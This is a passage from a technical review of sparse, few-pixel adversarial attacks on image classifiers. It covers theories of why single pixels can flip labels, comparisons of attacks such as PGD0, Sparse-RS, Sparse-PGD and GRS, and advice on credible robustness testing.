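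Several results fit this account. Success rates were lower on the original test set, which Su and colleagues attribute to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence there. For many of the vulnerable images, the attack could also produce more than one wrong class, particularly on VGG16, as one would expect near a place where several classes meet. When no single-pixel change altered an image's classification, changing three or five pixels often did.

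Whether an image is "near the boundary" depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the number of pixels changed, any image that one pixel can flip is near the boundary by definition, so its nearness doesn't explain why the attack works. In straight-line (ℓ2) distance, the successful changes were not small. They averaged about half the brightness range per channel, which corresponds to an average ℓ2 norm of at least 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the network, nearly twice the usual budget. The attack didn't try to keep the colour change small, so these were not the shortest routes to the boundary. If the margin were equally sensitive to all 1,024 pixels, spreading the change over the whole image would reach the boundary in 1/32 of the distance, or about 0.03.

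The account would be predictive if images with a short ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary were also the ones whose classification a single pixel could change. Measuring both on the same images would test this, but Su and colleagues did not do so.

### Does one pixel refute the linearity argument?

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that faint, image-wide attacks work because networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. Su and colleagues argue that this accumulation "might not be necessary" to explain why images are sensitive to small perturbations, because they fooled networks on a considerable number of images by changing only one pixel in each.

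An attacker doesn't need to change many inputs to change a classifier's answer. Goodfellow's argument concerns tiny changes at every pixel, whereas a one-pixel attack makes a large change at one. Both can shift a linear score, because the score changes by the sum of each input's weight times its change. Moving one value by 0.5 has the same effect as moving 50 equally weighted values by 0.01 each. A successful one-pixel attack is therefore compatible with linearity, though it can't be explained by many small input changes adding up.

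The linear picture also predicts that the faint attack is stronger. Moving every value by 8/255 is, in ℓ1 terms, at least 32 times as large a change as one pixel allows, so with equal weights it would have at least 32 times the effect. Su and colleagues list success rates of 93.67% on NiN and 90.93% on VGG for Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by the same small step, compared with about a third for one pixel. The faint attack does succeed more often, as predicted, but their comparison omits the step size, so it can't test the predicted ratio.

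Changes may also accumulate later in the network. The propagation maps show one pixel disturbing a large part of the deeper layers, and the next layer adds those disturbances together. Nobody has measured how much of the final change in the scores comes from a few strongly affected features and how much from many weakly affected ones. Measuring this would test the linearity argument better than counting the changed pixels does.

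### The Hamming-distance argument

The Hamming distance between two images, which is the ℓ0 size of their difference, is here the number of single values that differ. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a network with m classes should have targeted adversarial examples at a Hamming distance of about m, however many values the image contains.

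A simple classifier can divide the space of images with m flat surfaces. Each surface has a formula that is positive on one side and negative on the other, so a list of m signs identifies each region. Suppose there are three surfaces and the attacker wants to reach the region (+, −, +). If one input value has a positive weight in the first formula, a negative weight in the second and a positive weight in the third, raising it far enough will produce all three signs, whatever the other values are.

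With random weights and m surfaces, an image with more than 2^m values is likely to contain one that works on its own. For 20 surfaces, that is about a million values. If the attacker may combine two values, the image needs only about √(2^m/m) values, or about 230 for 20 surfaces. In a simulation with 20 surfaces and 250 values, the pairs together could reach about 35% of the roughly one million sign patterns, and this share rose towards 100% as the number of values increased. The requirement for pairs is an estimate, not a proof, because pairs that share a value reach some of the same patterns.

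The argument for deep networks applies to those built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers by zero. Such a network is piecewise linear: it follows one linear formula until some ReLU switches on or off, and then another. The attack goes as follows:

1. Take the image x to be attacked and any image y from the target class. The two may differ in every pixel.
2. Draw a straight line from x to y and record the network's m scores along it. The scores trace a path made of straight segments, from the scores of x to those of y.
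3. Return to x, choose m input values that may change, and freeze all the others.
4. Near x, the network is a linear map from these m values to the m scores. If the map is invertible, every small step in the scores corresponds to exactly one small step in the chosen values. Use this to follow the recorded path.
5. When a ReLU switches or the path turns, compute the new linear map and continue with the same m values.

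If the procedure reaches the end, the altered image has exactly the same scores as y but differs from x in at most m values. The procedure may take thousands of steps, but changing the same value again doesn't increase the Hamming distance. The argument would fail for ℓ2, where many small steps can add up to a long distance.

The procedure can get stuck if it crosses a ReLU boundary and the new linear map gives a step that leads straight back. Letting the attacker change one extra input value gives a choice of directions, some of which lead onwards, so the prediction is m + 1 rather than m. The steps can also keep shrinking and converge on a point short of the goal. Shamir and colleagues use random choices to get around such points but leave open whether they can always be avoided. They also assume that the boundaries have no special alignment and that the linear maps are invertible, as almost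 all random matrices are.

Their experiment used MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel grey images of handwritten digits in ten classes, and a network with one hidden layer and 95.72% accuracy. They chose the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images. By changing only these, they made the network give an image of a 7 the target scores for each of the other nine digits in turn. For the 3, all ten scores matched the target to two decimal places. Many runs failed to converge, and the method found no solution with ten pixels.

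For CIFAR-10 the prediction is also 11 values, which fit into four colour pixels, close to the range of few-pixel attacks. But the argument doesn't fully explain these attacks, because it counts the values needed to reproduce all the target's scores, while a wrong label only requires one wrong class to overtake the true one. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the prediction is 1,001 values, or at least 334 colour pixels, yet a single pixel was enough on 16% of the images tried on AlexNet.

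More seriously, the argument lets every input value range from minus to plus infinity. Without limits on these values, fooling a linear classifier is trivial, because the gap between two scores changes at a constant rate as one input value changes. Unless that rate is zero, a large enough change reverses which score is higher. The argument doesn't settle whether one pixel can do this when values must stay between 0 and 1. Shamir and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't apply directly to images, and list the trade-off between the number of changes and their size as an open problem.

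The same limit applies to their conjecture that adversarial training cannot remove sparse adversarial examples, which rests on the trained network still being piecewise linear and having the same number of classes. Even if the conjecture is true for unbounded pixel values, training could still push the examples outside the valid pixel range. The argument does give linearity a role in sparse attacks, which makes the success of one-pixel attacks weaker evidence against linearity.

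### Concentration of measure

Other results hold for every classifier, not just neural networks. They rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of random points in many dimensions to lie close to any set that isn't very small.

For example, a sequence of 3,072 fair coin tosses can be labeled "low" if it has at most 1,536 heads and "high" otherwise. The number of heads typically differs from 1,536 by only about 28, so about 98% of sequences are either already low or can be made low by turning over at most 55 coins, which is about √3,072. The number of coins that must be turned over to reach this share grows with the square root of the total number of coins. However, turning over a single coin can change the label of only about 3% of sequences, those with exactly 1,536 or 1,537 heads.

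Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, apply this to classifiers. They assume that the n parts of an input are statistically independent. If a classifier errs on a share p of inputs, then the share of inputs within b changed parts of an error is at least

1 − e^(−b²/n) / p

For n = 3,072 and an error rate of 10%, b must reach 96 before the formula guarantees that half of all inputs are vulnerable. If each part is instead a whole colour pixel, n is 1,024 and the same guarantee requires 56 pixels. The formula proves only that the errors exist, but for inputs of this kind, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find them in polynomial time.

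Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, drop the independence assumption. They place the images in the cube [0,1]^n and assume that the density of a class, relative to an even spread over the cube, never exceeds some number U. They also assume that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. A random image of the class is then misclassified, or becomes so after at most b changed values, with probability at least

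1 − 2U · e^(−b²/n)

The bound is strongest when U is 1, its smallest possible value, which means that the images of the class fill the cube evenly. For n = 3,072 it then gives:

| Changed values | Guaranteed share misclassified before or after the change |
|---|---|
| 1 to 46 | none |
| 47 | 3% |
| 55 | 25% |
| 66 | 52% |
| 96 | 90% |

The formula gives a negative number for one changed value, or for the three values of one colour pixel, so it guarantees nothing in either case. A separate theorem in the same paper guarantees only that at least one vulnerable image exists, and only for 33 or more changed values.

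Real photographs are much less evenly spread, which weakens the bound further. Suppose the images of a class were spread evenly over a smaller cube that covered half the range of each value. U would then be 2^3,072, and the formula would guarantee that half the images were vulnerable only if an attacker could change 2,559 of the 3,072 values. Shafahi and colleagues note that the true density of image classes is unknown, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real images are concentrated in the required sense.

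The number of dimensions also explains less than the √n formula suggests. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to 56 × 56 pixels, or 3,136 values, slightly more than in a CIFAR-10 image. CIFAR-10 classifiers were still far easier to fool with ℓ2 changes than classifiers for the enlarged digits, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the image distributions, because photographs vary in more complex ways than digits.

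Shamir and colleagues also object that the natural images of a class may be a tiny part of the region that a classifier assigns to it, and may lie deep inside that region. Most points in the region could then be near the boundary even if the natural images were not.

Concentration therefore does not explain why one-pixel attacks succeed. Under their assumptions, the theorems set a minimum level of vulnerability for every classifier, and for one-pixel changes that minimum is zero. When a single pixel fools a network, the cause must be something the network learned or a property of the images that the theorems leave out. These results don't rule out a classifier that withstands every one-pixel change, which is mildly encouraging for defenders.

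### Transformers and models trained on captions

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers called a token. One pixel at first affects only one token, but the network's layers then exchange information between all the tokens. Morshed and colleagues found no measurement of whether using patches weakens the effect of one pixel, and they warn against treating this lack of data as evidence that newer designs are either safer or more vulnerable.

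A vision transformer's structure alone doesn't determine how much one pixel can change its answer. A standard transformer computes each token from weighted sums of a patch's pixel values, so a pixel's influence depends on its learned weights as well as the patch size. Later layers can then pass the change to every other token at once, whereas in a convolutional network it spreads gradually as receptive fields widen.

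The closest measurements use at least four pixels. In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) attacked two ordinary ImageNet classifiers and four models that match images with captions. For each model, they changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels in each of 100 correctly classified ImageNet images, using differential evolution with up to 30,000 queries per image. They either scattered the pixels freely or arranged them in a line or square. The table shows the best targeted result for each model with 16 pixels, at most 0.03% of the image.

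| Model | Image-processing part | Accuracy before attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | convolutional | 54.4% | 74% |
| CLIP | transformer | 56.0% | 68% |
| GroupViT | transformer | 31.9% | over 55% |
| AltCLIP | transformer | 69.9% | almost 50% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 80.9% | at most 45% |
| VAN | convolutional | 80.2% | 25% |

Patches don't make a model immune, since four scattered pixels were enough to force a chosen wrong label on half of the CLIP images. The table also doesn't show whether transformers or convolutional networks are more vulnerable, because the most and least vulnerable models are both convolutional. Botocan and colleagues suspect that training matters more than architecture. ResNet-50 and VAN learned the ImageNet classes directly, while the other four models learned from images and text. The two directly trained models are also the most accurate,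 so larger margins could explain part of their advantage. Accuracy cannot explain everything, since GroupViT is by far the least accurate model but resisted the attack better than ALIGN and CLIP.

The best arrangement of pixels differed between models, which hints at the mechanism. Against CLIP, scattered pixels succeeded on 50% to 68% of images, depending on how many were changed, while a solid square succeeded on only 33% to 50%. Botocan and colleagues suggest that scattered pixels disturb more tokens. Against ALIGN, whose convolutional part uses 3 × 3 filters, the square worked best. Its success rose from 58% for a 2 × 2 square to 71% for 3 × 3, but only to 74% for 4 × 4. An untargeted 4 × 4 square succeeded on 99% of ALIGN images. The gain beyond 3 × 3 may have been small because a 3 × 3 square already matches the filter size, but the researchers did not test other filter sizes. With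 100 images per model, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

If scattered pixels work by reaching several tokens, transformers might withstand a single pixel better than these results suggest, because it reaches only one. But larger patches did not give more protection here. CLIP, whose patches are 32 × 32 pixels, was easier to fool than AltCLIP, whose patches are 14 × 14. This is weak evidence about patch size, because AltCLIP is also deeper, wider and more accurate.

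*One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) reports a one-pixel attack that works on any input to a vision transformer. However, the work also involves poisoned training samples, so its result doesn't show how often one pixel fools a transformer trained on clean data. To find out, a tester would have to train a transformer and a convolutional network on the same images to similar accuracy, then run the same one-pixel search on both.

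## Stronger attacks with a fixed number of pixels

There are more than 10^41 ways to choose which 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image to change, not counting the choice of colours. Differential evolution searches poorly even with far fewer pixels. In the results of Su and colleagues, changing five pixels instead of three may not have improved the attack at all.

Later attacks search much more effectively. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a combination of three attacks as its reference. On a ResNet-18 without adversarial training, this combination left 20.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly classified with a budget of three pixels, 5.7% with five and 0.1% with ten.

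Every attack involves choosing which pixels to change and what colours to give them. The colours are easier to choose because each channel varies continuously between 0 and 1, so a gradient can guide the choice. A pixel is either changed or not, so the attacks differ mainly in how they search over positions.

### Early gradient methods

The Jacobian saliency map attack uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value, to estimate which input values to change to push the image towards a target class. It changes the most promising ones and repeats the process until the label changes.

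The Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 attack starts from a change to the whole image, found with an ℓ2 attack, and undoes the changes to the pixels that seem to matter least. It estimates how much each pixel's change contributes to the error by multiplying the change by the gradient at that pixel.

Both methods leave many needless changes in place. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, compared them with two black-box attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with 90.62% accuracy. All four succeeded on at least 99.5% of the correctly classified images, but with very different numbers of pixels:

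| Attack | Access | Mean pixels changed | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian saliency map | white-box | 54.5 | 47 |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 | white-box | 16.55 | 11 |
| Pointwise | black-box | 4.63 | 3 |
| CornerSearch | black-box | 2.75 | 2 |

A tester who relied on either gradient method with a budget of ten pixels would have concluded that at least half of these images were safe, but CornerSearch changed the label of at least half with two pixels.

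### PGD0: projecting onto the ℓ0 ball

The saliency map and Carlini-Wagner attacks look for the smallest set of pixels that works. Croce and Hein's PGD0 instead fixes the pixel budget t in advance and adapts projected gradient descent to it. Each iteration first takes a step along the gradient of the loss:

y = x_current + η · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

Dividing by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient makes the total movement over all values equal to η. The result y usually differs from the original in every pixel and may lie outside the image box, so the attack replaces it by the nearest image in the ℓ0 ball:

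1. Clip every value of y to the range from 0 to 1, and call the result z.
2. For each pixel i, compute the gain ‖y_i − x_i‖² − ‖y_i − z_i‖², where x is the original image and the squares run over all three channels.
3. Keep the clipped colours of the t pixels with the largest gains, and reset all other pixels to their original colours.

The gain measures how much closer the result stays to y if the attack keeps a pixel's new colour instead of resetting it. Suppose a grey image has four pixels and t is 2:

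| Pixel | Original x | After step y | Clipped z | Squared distance if reset | Squared distance if kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The attack keeps pixels 1 and 3 and returns (0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 0.6). Pixel 2 moved furthest in the gradient step, but it was already near the edge of the box, so keeping it would achieve little. The returned image is at a squared distance of 0.50 from y, compared with 0.53 if the attack had kept pixels 1 and 2.

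The projection is therefore exact and takes little compute, even though the ℓ0 ball is not convex. The attack's weakness is that it relies on the gradient to choose pixels, so it chooses the wrong ones when the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a large change. In their CIFAR-10 tests, Croce and colleagues set η so high that a value moves by 0.5 on average, and values with large gradients move much further. If a step of length s would take an unchanged value past the edge of the box, a distance r away, the value's gain is s² − (s − r)² = 2sr − r². For long steps this is roughly 2sr, which is proportional to the gradient times the available room. PGD0 then ranks pixels by the improvement that the gradient predicts from moving their values all the way to the edge of the box.

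PGD0 was still a good, fast attack on small images. With ten pixels, it reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 7.0%, compared with 2.2% for the slower CornerSearch. With 100 pixels on a nine-class version of ImageNet, PGD0 succeeded on 39.3% of images and CornerSearch on 64.0%.

### Searching with scores alone

CornerSearch begins by changing each pixel in turn to each of the eight colours whose channels are all either 0 or 1. This takes 8,192 trials for a CIFAR-10 image. If any trial changes the label, the attack stops. Otherwise it ranks the single-pixel changes by how much they raise a wrong class's score relative to the correct class's, and combines changes drawn at random from the top 100. The probability of being drawn falls with rank, and the first change is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the last. The attack combines more and more pixels until the label changes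 or it reaches its limit, which was 50 pixels in the comparison above.

The opening pass is also a thorough one-pixel test. It covers every position in 8,192 evaluations, fewer than the 12,400 to 20,000 that successful runs of differential evolution needed on average. It misses only errors that occur with an intermediate colour but not with any extreme colour. For a 224 × 224 image, however, the pass takes 401,408 evaluations before the attack has combined any pixels.

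Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, drops the exhaustive pass. It always changes exactly t pixels and tries to improve the set:

1. Choose t pixels at random and give each a random corner colour.
2. Reset some of them to their original colours, and give the same number of new pixels random corner colours.
3. Run the classifier. Keep the new set if the margin has fallen, otherwise return to the old one.
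4. Repeat, exchanging fewer pixels as the search goes on, until the label changes or the query limit is reached.

Zhong and Liu tuned the starting rate for their 20-pixel tests. With their setting and the published schedule, the search starts by exchanging eight pixels at a time, and from the 4,000th of 10,000 queries it exchanges one. The larger early exchanges find a promising region quickly, and the smaller later ones refine it.

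Step 3 is why such a simple method works. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a model in which 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels help the attacker, and a 20-pixel attack succeeds once it includes ten of them. A search that exchanges one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average. A search that accepts every exchange, without useful guidance, succeeds about once in 70 million steps. Real networks are more complicated, but the paper found correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 between the actual effect of an exchange and the effect predicted from adding one pixel and removing the other separately.

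On ImageNet, Sparse-RS with 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, fooled a VGG network on 97.6% of correctly classified images and a ResNet-50 on 94.6%. The median number of queries was 88 for the VGG and 150 for the ResNet-50. With 150 pixels, it fooled both networks on every image. When the attack had to force a randomly chosen wrong class, it still succeeded on more than 95% of images with 150 pixels, but the median rose to several thousand queries.

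Sparse-RS also beat PGD0, which had access to the gradients. With 50 pixels, the VGG network's error rate was 98.2% under Sparse-RS and 87.0% under PGD0. For the ResNet-50, the rates were 95.8% and 81.2%. These rates include images the networks misclassified without an attack.

### Sparse-PGD

Random search wastes queries when the gradient is informative. Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD uses the gradient for both colours and positions, but handles them separately. It writes the change as

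δ = p ⊙ m

where p, the magnitude tensor, holds a proposed colour change for every pixel, and m, the mask, is 1 for each of the t selected pixels and 0 for the rest. The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of p is multiplied by the mask value of its pixel. The image box is the only limit on p, so the attack can update it as in ordinary ℓ∞ PGD, with sign steps of 0.25.

The mask cannot change gradually, so the attack keeps a list m̃ of real-valued scores, one per pixel, and sets the mask to 1 for the t highest. If t is 2 and four pixels have scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.5, the mask selects the first two. If a gradient step then raises the third score to 0.5, the third pixel replaces the second. If the step raises it only to 0.35, the mask stays the same, but the next step starts from 0.35.

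Selecting the highest scores has no useful derivative, because small changes to the scores usually leave the mask unchanged. Zhong and Liu therefore compute the gradient as if the mask were the sigmoid of the scores, a smooth function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The update for a score then depends on the loss gradient at its pixel, the colour change proposed there and the slope of the sigmoid.

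The attack can update the colours with either of two gradients. The projected gradient is zero outside the mask, so only the colours of selected pixels change. The unprojected gradient replaces the mask with the sigmoid values. Because these are always positive and the update uses only the gradient's signs, every pixel's proposed colour moves by a full step. A pixel that enters the mask later therefore already has a colour the attack has been adjusting. Neither version is stronger on every model.

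If the mask stays the same for three iterations in a row without success, the attack draws new random scores. This restart matters a great deal. Zhong and Liu added the parts one by one, attacking a CIFAR-10 model trained for an ℓ1 budget, with 20 pixels:

| Version of the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate colours and binary mask | 58.0% |
| With continuous scores for the mask | 33.9% |
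| With random restarts | 18.1% |

Separating colours from positions made the attack worse at first. It helped only when the mask could accumulate small steps and move away from badly chosen positions.

Sparse-PGD performs far better than Sparse-RS when the attacker is limited to fewer than about 1,000 iterations, which makes it practical for adversarial training. It also did better when Zhong and Liu made the altered images on one network and tried them on another. When images made on VGG11 were tried on ResNet-18, 43.9% of Sparse-PGD's projected attacks succeeded, compared with 28.4% for Sparse-RS. The attack setting in that experiment must have been much weaker than in their main tests, because even on the ResNet-18 for which the images were made, the attacks succeeded only 33% to 53% of the time. In the main 20-pixel test, they left an ordinary ResNet-18 with no correct classifications.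 The experiment is therefore better evidence for the ranking of the two attacks than for their exact success rates.

### Smooth counts, labels alone and learned search

σ-zero, the attack by Cinà and colleagues, replaces the count itself with something smooth. Instead of adding 1 for each changed value, it adds

δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

With σ at 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.01 as 0.09 and no change as 0. Gradient descent can lower this sum but not a plain count. The attack alternates between finding a wrong label and reducing the number of changed values. Heshmati and colleagues use a similar function but combine a pixel's three channels in one term, so their version counts pixels.

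With a budget of 20 pixels, σ-zero left 18.8% to 37.1% of images correctly classified on nine published robust CIFAR-10 models, while the best combination of other attacks left 4.7% to 13.7%. This test puts σ-zero at a disadvantage because the attack minimises the number of changed values without using the pixel budget. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet with 50 pixels, and on one adversarially trained ResNet-50 σ-zero did slightly better than the combination, leaving 6.9% against 7.6%. An attack that minimises the number of changes can therefore be a useful extra check, but its failure to cause a misclassification within the budget is weak evidence of robustness.

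Some attackers see only the predicted label. They can't tell whether a change has brought the image closer to an error until the label flips, so their attacks start from an image that is already misclassified. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. The Pointwise attack starts from a heavily altered image and restores original pixels one at a time, as long as the label stays wrong. SparseEvo uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose which pixels to restore. Both can get stuck with more changed pixels than necessary. In Croce and Hein's ten-pixel test on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the Pointwise attack left 15.2% of images correctly classified, seven times as many as CornerSearch, which also uses the classifier's scores.

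Other attacks use reinforcement learning to train an agent that proposes pixels and colours. In RFPAR, the agent explores until its reward stops improving, fixes the best change found so far and starts again from the altered image. SegPAR adapts this method to segmentation models, which label every pixel of a scene, and uses only their labels. Song and colleagues found that the reward they had carried over from RFPAR counted every label that differed from the previous step, so the agent was also rewarded when a label it had made wrong became correct again. SegPAR instead compares labels with those for the original image, and lets the agent explore each class of object separately.

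On street scenes, SegPAR used about 1,000 queries to cut a DeepLabv3 model's overlap score from 0.798 to 0.101, where 1 is a perfect segmentation. It changed 3.33% of the pixels, roughly 33 times the share changed in the 50-pixel ImageNet tests. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier would perform against a few-pixel attack, but the mistake in the old reward could occur in any attack that accumulates changes step by step.

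### How a weak attack gives itself away

Zhong and Liu ran several 20-pixel attacks on the same CIFAR-10 models, and the table shows the robust accuracy under each attack. The last column counts an image as correct only if it survives Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also rewards consistent answers on original and altered images.

| Model trained with | Unaltered images | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Combined |
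|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes (GD) | 87.4% | 25.2% | 9.0% | 15.6% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| ℓ2 changes (PORT) | 89.8% | 17.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| PGD0, TRADES | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD, standard | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, TRADES | 89.8% | 86.1% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

The model trained with PGD0 and TRADES keeps 61.1% accuracy under PGD0 but 4.5% under the combined attack. Training made it resistant to PGD0, but 20-pixel changes that cause misclassification still exist. A test that reuses the training attack cannot distinguish this from robustness to 20-pixel changes in general.

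A black-box attack that beats white-box attacks is another warning. An attacker with access to the gradients could ignore them and run the black-box search, so the true robust accuracy against white-box attackers can't be higher than against black-box ones. On the last model, the five gradient attacks that Zhong and Liu tried left robust accuracy between 81.7% and 88.3%, but Sparse-RS lowered it to 61.8%. Each gradient attack must have missed harmful changes on at least 19.9% of the test images. Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that the gradients don't lead the attack to errors that exist.

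Raising the pixel budget gives a cheap further check. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* did this on the model that Zhong and Liu trained with Sparse-PGD in the standard way:

| Pixels | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| 30 | 72.0% | 19.5% |

Under the gradient attack, the model's accuracy falls by only eight points when the attacker can change six times as many pixels. Such a flat curve could mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak, so a tester should also try a different kind of attack. Here, accuracy collapses under random search.

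Sparse-RS, however, was weaker than the unprojected Sparse-PGD on the ℓ2-trained model PORT in the table, where it left nearly twice as many images correctly classified. Testing with random search alone would therefore have overstated that model's robustness.

Some models require too much computation for gradient-based attacks. ABS and Binary ABS, two classifiers of handwritten digits, run 50 steps of optimisation, repeated 1,000 times, for each prediction. An earlier black-box attack with 12 pixels had produced error rates of 31% on ABS and 23% on Binary ABS. Croce and colleagues ran Sparse-RS on 100 images and found error rates of 55% and 51%.

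### Where the gradient can be trusted

Under the linear approximation used earlier, a change v to one pixel alters the margin by g·v, the sum of the three channel terms. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error of this prediction by

|actual change − g·v| ≤ 3λ/2

where λ limits how fast the gradient itself can vary as the pixel's colour changes. For a full change to one pixel, this error can be as large as the predicted effect.

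The paper then measured how reliable the predictions are in the middle of an attack. On nine published robust CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was between 0.10 and 0.28. On the two models trained with Sparse-PGD it was −0.29 and −0.13, so choosing pixels by gradient tended to select the wrong ones. This fits the finding that gradient attacks failed on the same two models. On two robust ImageNet models, the pixels predicted to work best should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 but raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

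The gradient is more reliable for other purposes. Its sign predicts a good colour for a new pixel better than its size predicts a good position. On the robust ImageNet models, it was also much better at identifying which changed pixels contributed least (rank correlation of about 0.64) than at identifying good new ones (about 0.1).

The paper builds these findings into Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Like Sparse-RS, GRS exchanges pixels and keeps the new set only if the true margin falls. It uses the gradient to pick promising new pixels more often and remove weak ones more often, and it sets each new colour by the gradient's sign. Because the gradient can repeatedly rank the same unhelpful pixels highly, GRS doesn't propose a pixel twice until it has accepted an exchange.

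GRS was significantly stronger than the combined attack on eight of 18 main settings (13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet) and level with it on nine. On the TRADES model trained with Sparse-PGD, it lowered the measured accuracy from 61.3% to 58.0%. It was weaker on one ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 model, where it left 6.4% of images correctly classified instead of 4.7%. Making GRS accept every exchange left 9 to 29 percentage points more images correctly classified, a far larger effect than removing any other part that was tested.

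On the TRADES model, GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points, and removing GRS's gradient-based parts makes it weaker, even though none of the paper's measurements suggests that the gradient should help. This result remains unexplained, but measuring single exchanges evidently misses something that matters over a whole search.

### What a credible test runs

The combined attack in these comparisons is Sparse-AutoAttack, which Zhong and Liu assembled as a standard test. It runs Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, then Sparse-PGD with the projected gradient, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations. Each later attack runs only on the images that earlier ones failed to break. This saves time without changing the result, because an image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail on it. The attacks are untargeted because Zhong and Liu found that one longer untargeted run is more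 effective than several shorter targeted runs using the same amount of computation.

They also applied the test to larger images (224 × 224), using 200 pixels (0.4% of the image) on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, and 600 pixels (1.2%) on German traffic signs.

| Data and training | Unaltered images | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
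|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 83.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100, PGD0 | 76.0% | 1.8% | 18.8% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| ImageNet-100, Sparse-PGD | 86.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% | 61.4% | 61.2% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 18.0% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs, PGD0 | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs, Sparse-PGD | 99.8% | 88.6% | 96.2% | 88.4% | 85.4% |

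For traffic signs, random search is misleading. The PGD0-trained model keeps 37.6% accuracy against it, but 0% against either version of Sparse-PGD. In the last row, accuracy is 88.6% under one attack and 88.4% under another, but only 85.4% under both together. The two attacks succeed on partly different images, so their similar scores don't justify leaving one out.

The traffic-sign budget counts pixels in resized pictures. The originals measure between 15 × 15 and 250 × 250 pixels, and Zhong and Liu scaled them all to 224 × 224 before the attack. One pixel of the smallest pictures becomes about 220 pixels, which the attack can change separately, creating detail that the original file could not have contained. The results therefore measure a network's robustness to changes in its resized input, and are weaker evidence about stickers on a sign or faults in a camera.

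On one Tesla V100 graphics card, Sparse-AutoAttack took 148 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on the TRADES model, or about a day for the full test set of 10,000. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* used a newer card and other models, and timed the same three attacks at 9 to 12 minutes per 1,000 images and GRS at less than three minutes.

A tester with access to the gradients should run Sparse-AutoAttack, add GRS where possible and count every image that either one breaks. On the TRADES model this gives a robust accuracy of 56.3%, compared with 61.3% for Sparse-AutoAttack alone and 58.0% for GRS alone. The report should also give each attack's result, since a large gap between attacks reveals gradient masking or an unfinished search. Sparse-RS, for example, was still finding new errors when Zhong and Liu stopped it at 10,000 queries.

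## From counting pixels to a convex set

An attack needs to find only one image that fools the classifier, but showing that no such image exists requires ruling out every choice of pixels and colours. A convex relaxation avoids checking each choice separately. It replaces the ℓ0 ball with a convex set that contains it, usually by limiting the ℓ1 norm instead of the pixel count. A classifier that labels everything in the larger set correctly also withstands every few-pixel change. But the larger set also contains other images, and the classifier may fail on those.

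### The convex envelope of a count

For a single value x, the count is 0 if x is 0 and 1 otherwise. It jumps at zero, so it is not convex. Stanford University's lecture slides *ℓ1-Norm Methods for Convex-Cardinality Problems* define the convex envelope of a function on a set as the largest convex function that never exceeds that function on the set.

Between −1 and 1, the envelope of the count is |x|. This function is convex and never exceeds the count in that range. Now take any other convex function g that stays at or below the count. Then g(0) is at most 0 and g(1) is at most 1, so for x between 0 and 1

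g(x) ≤ (1 − x) · g(0) + x · g(1) ≤ x

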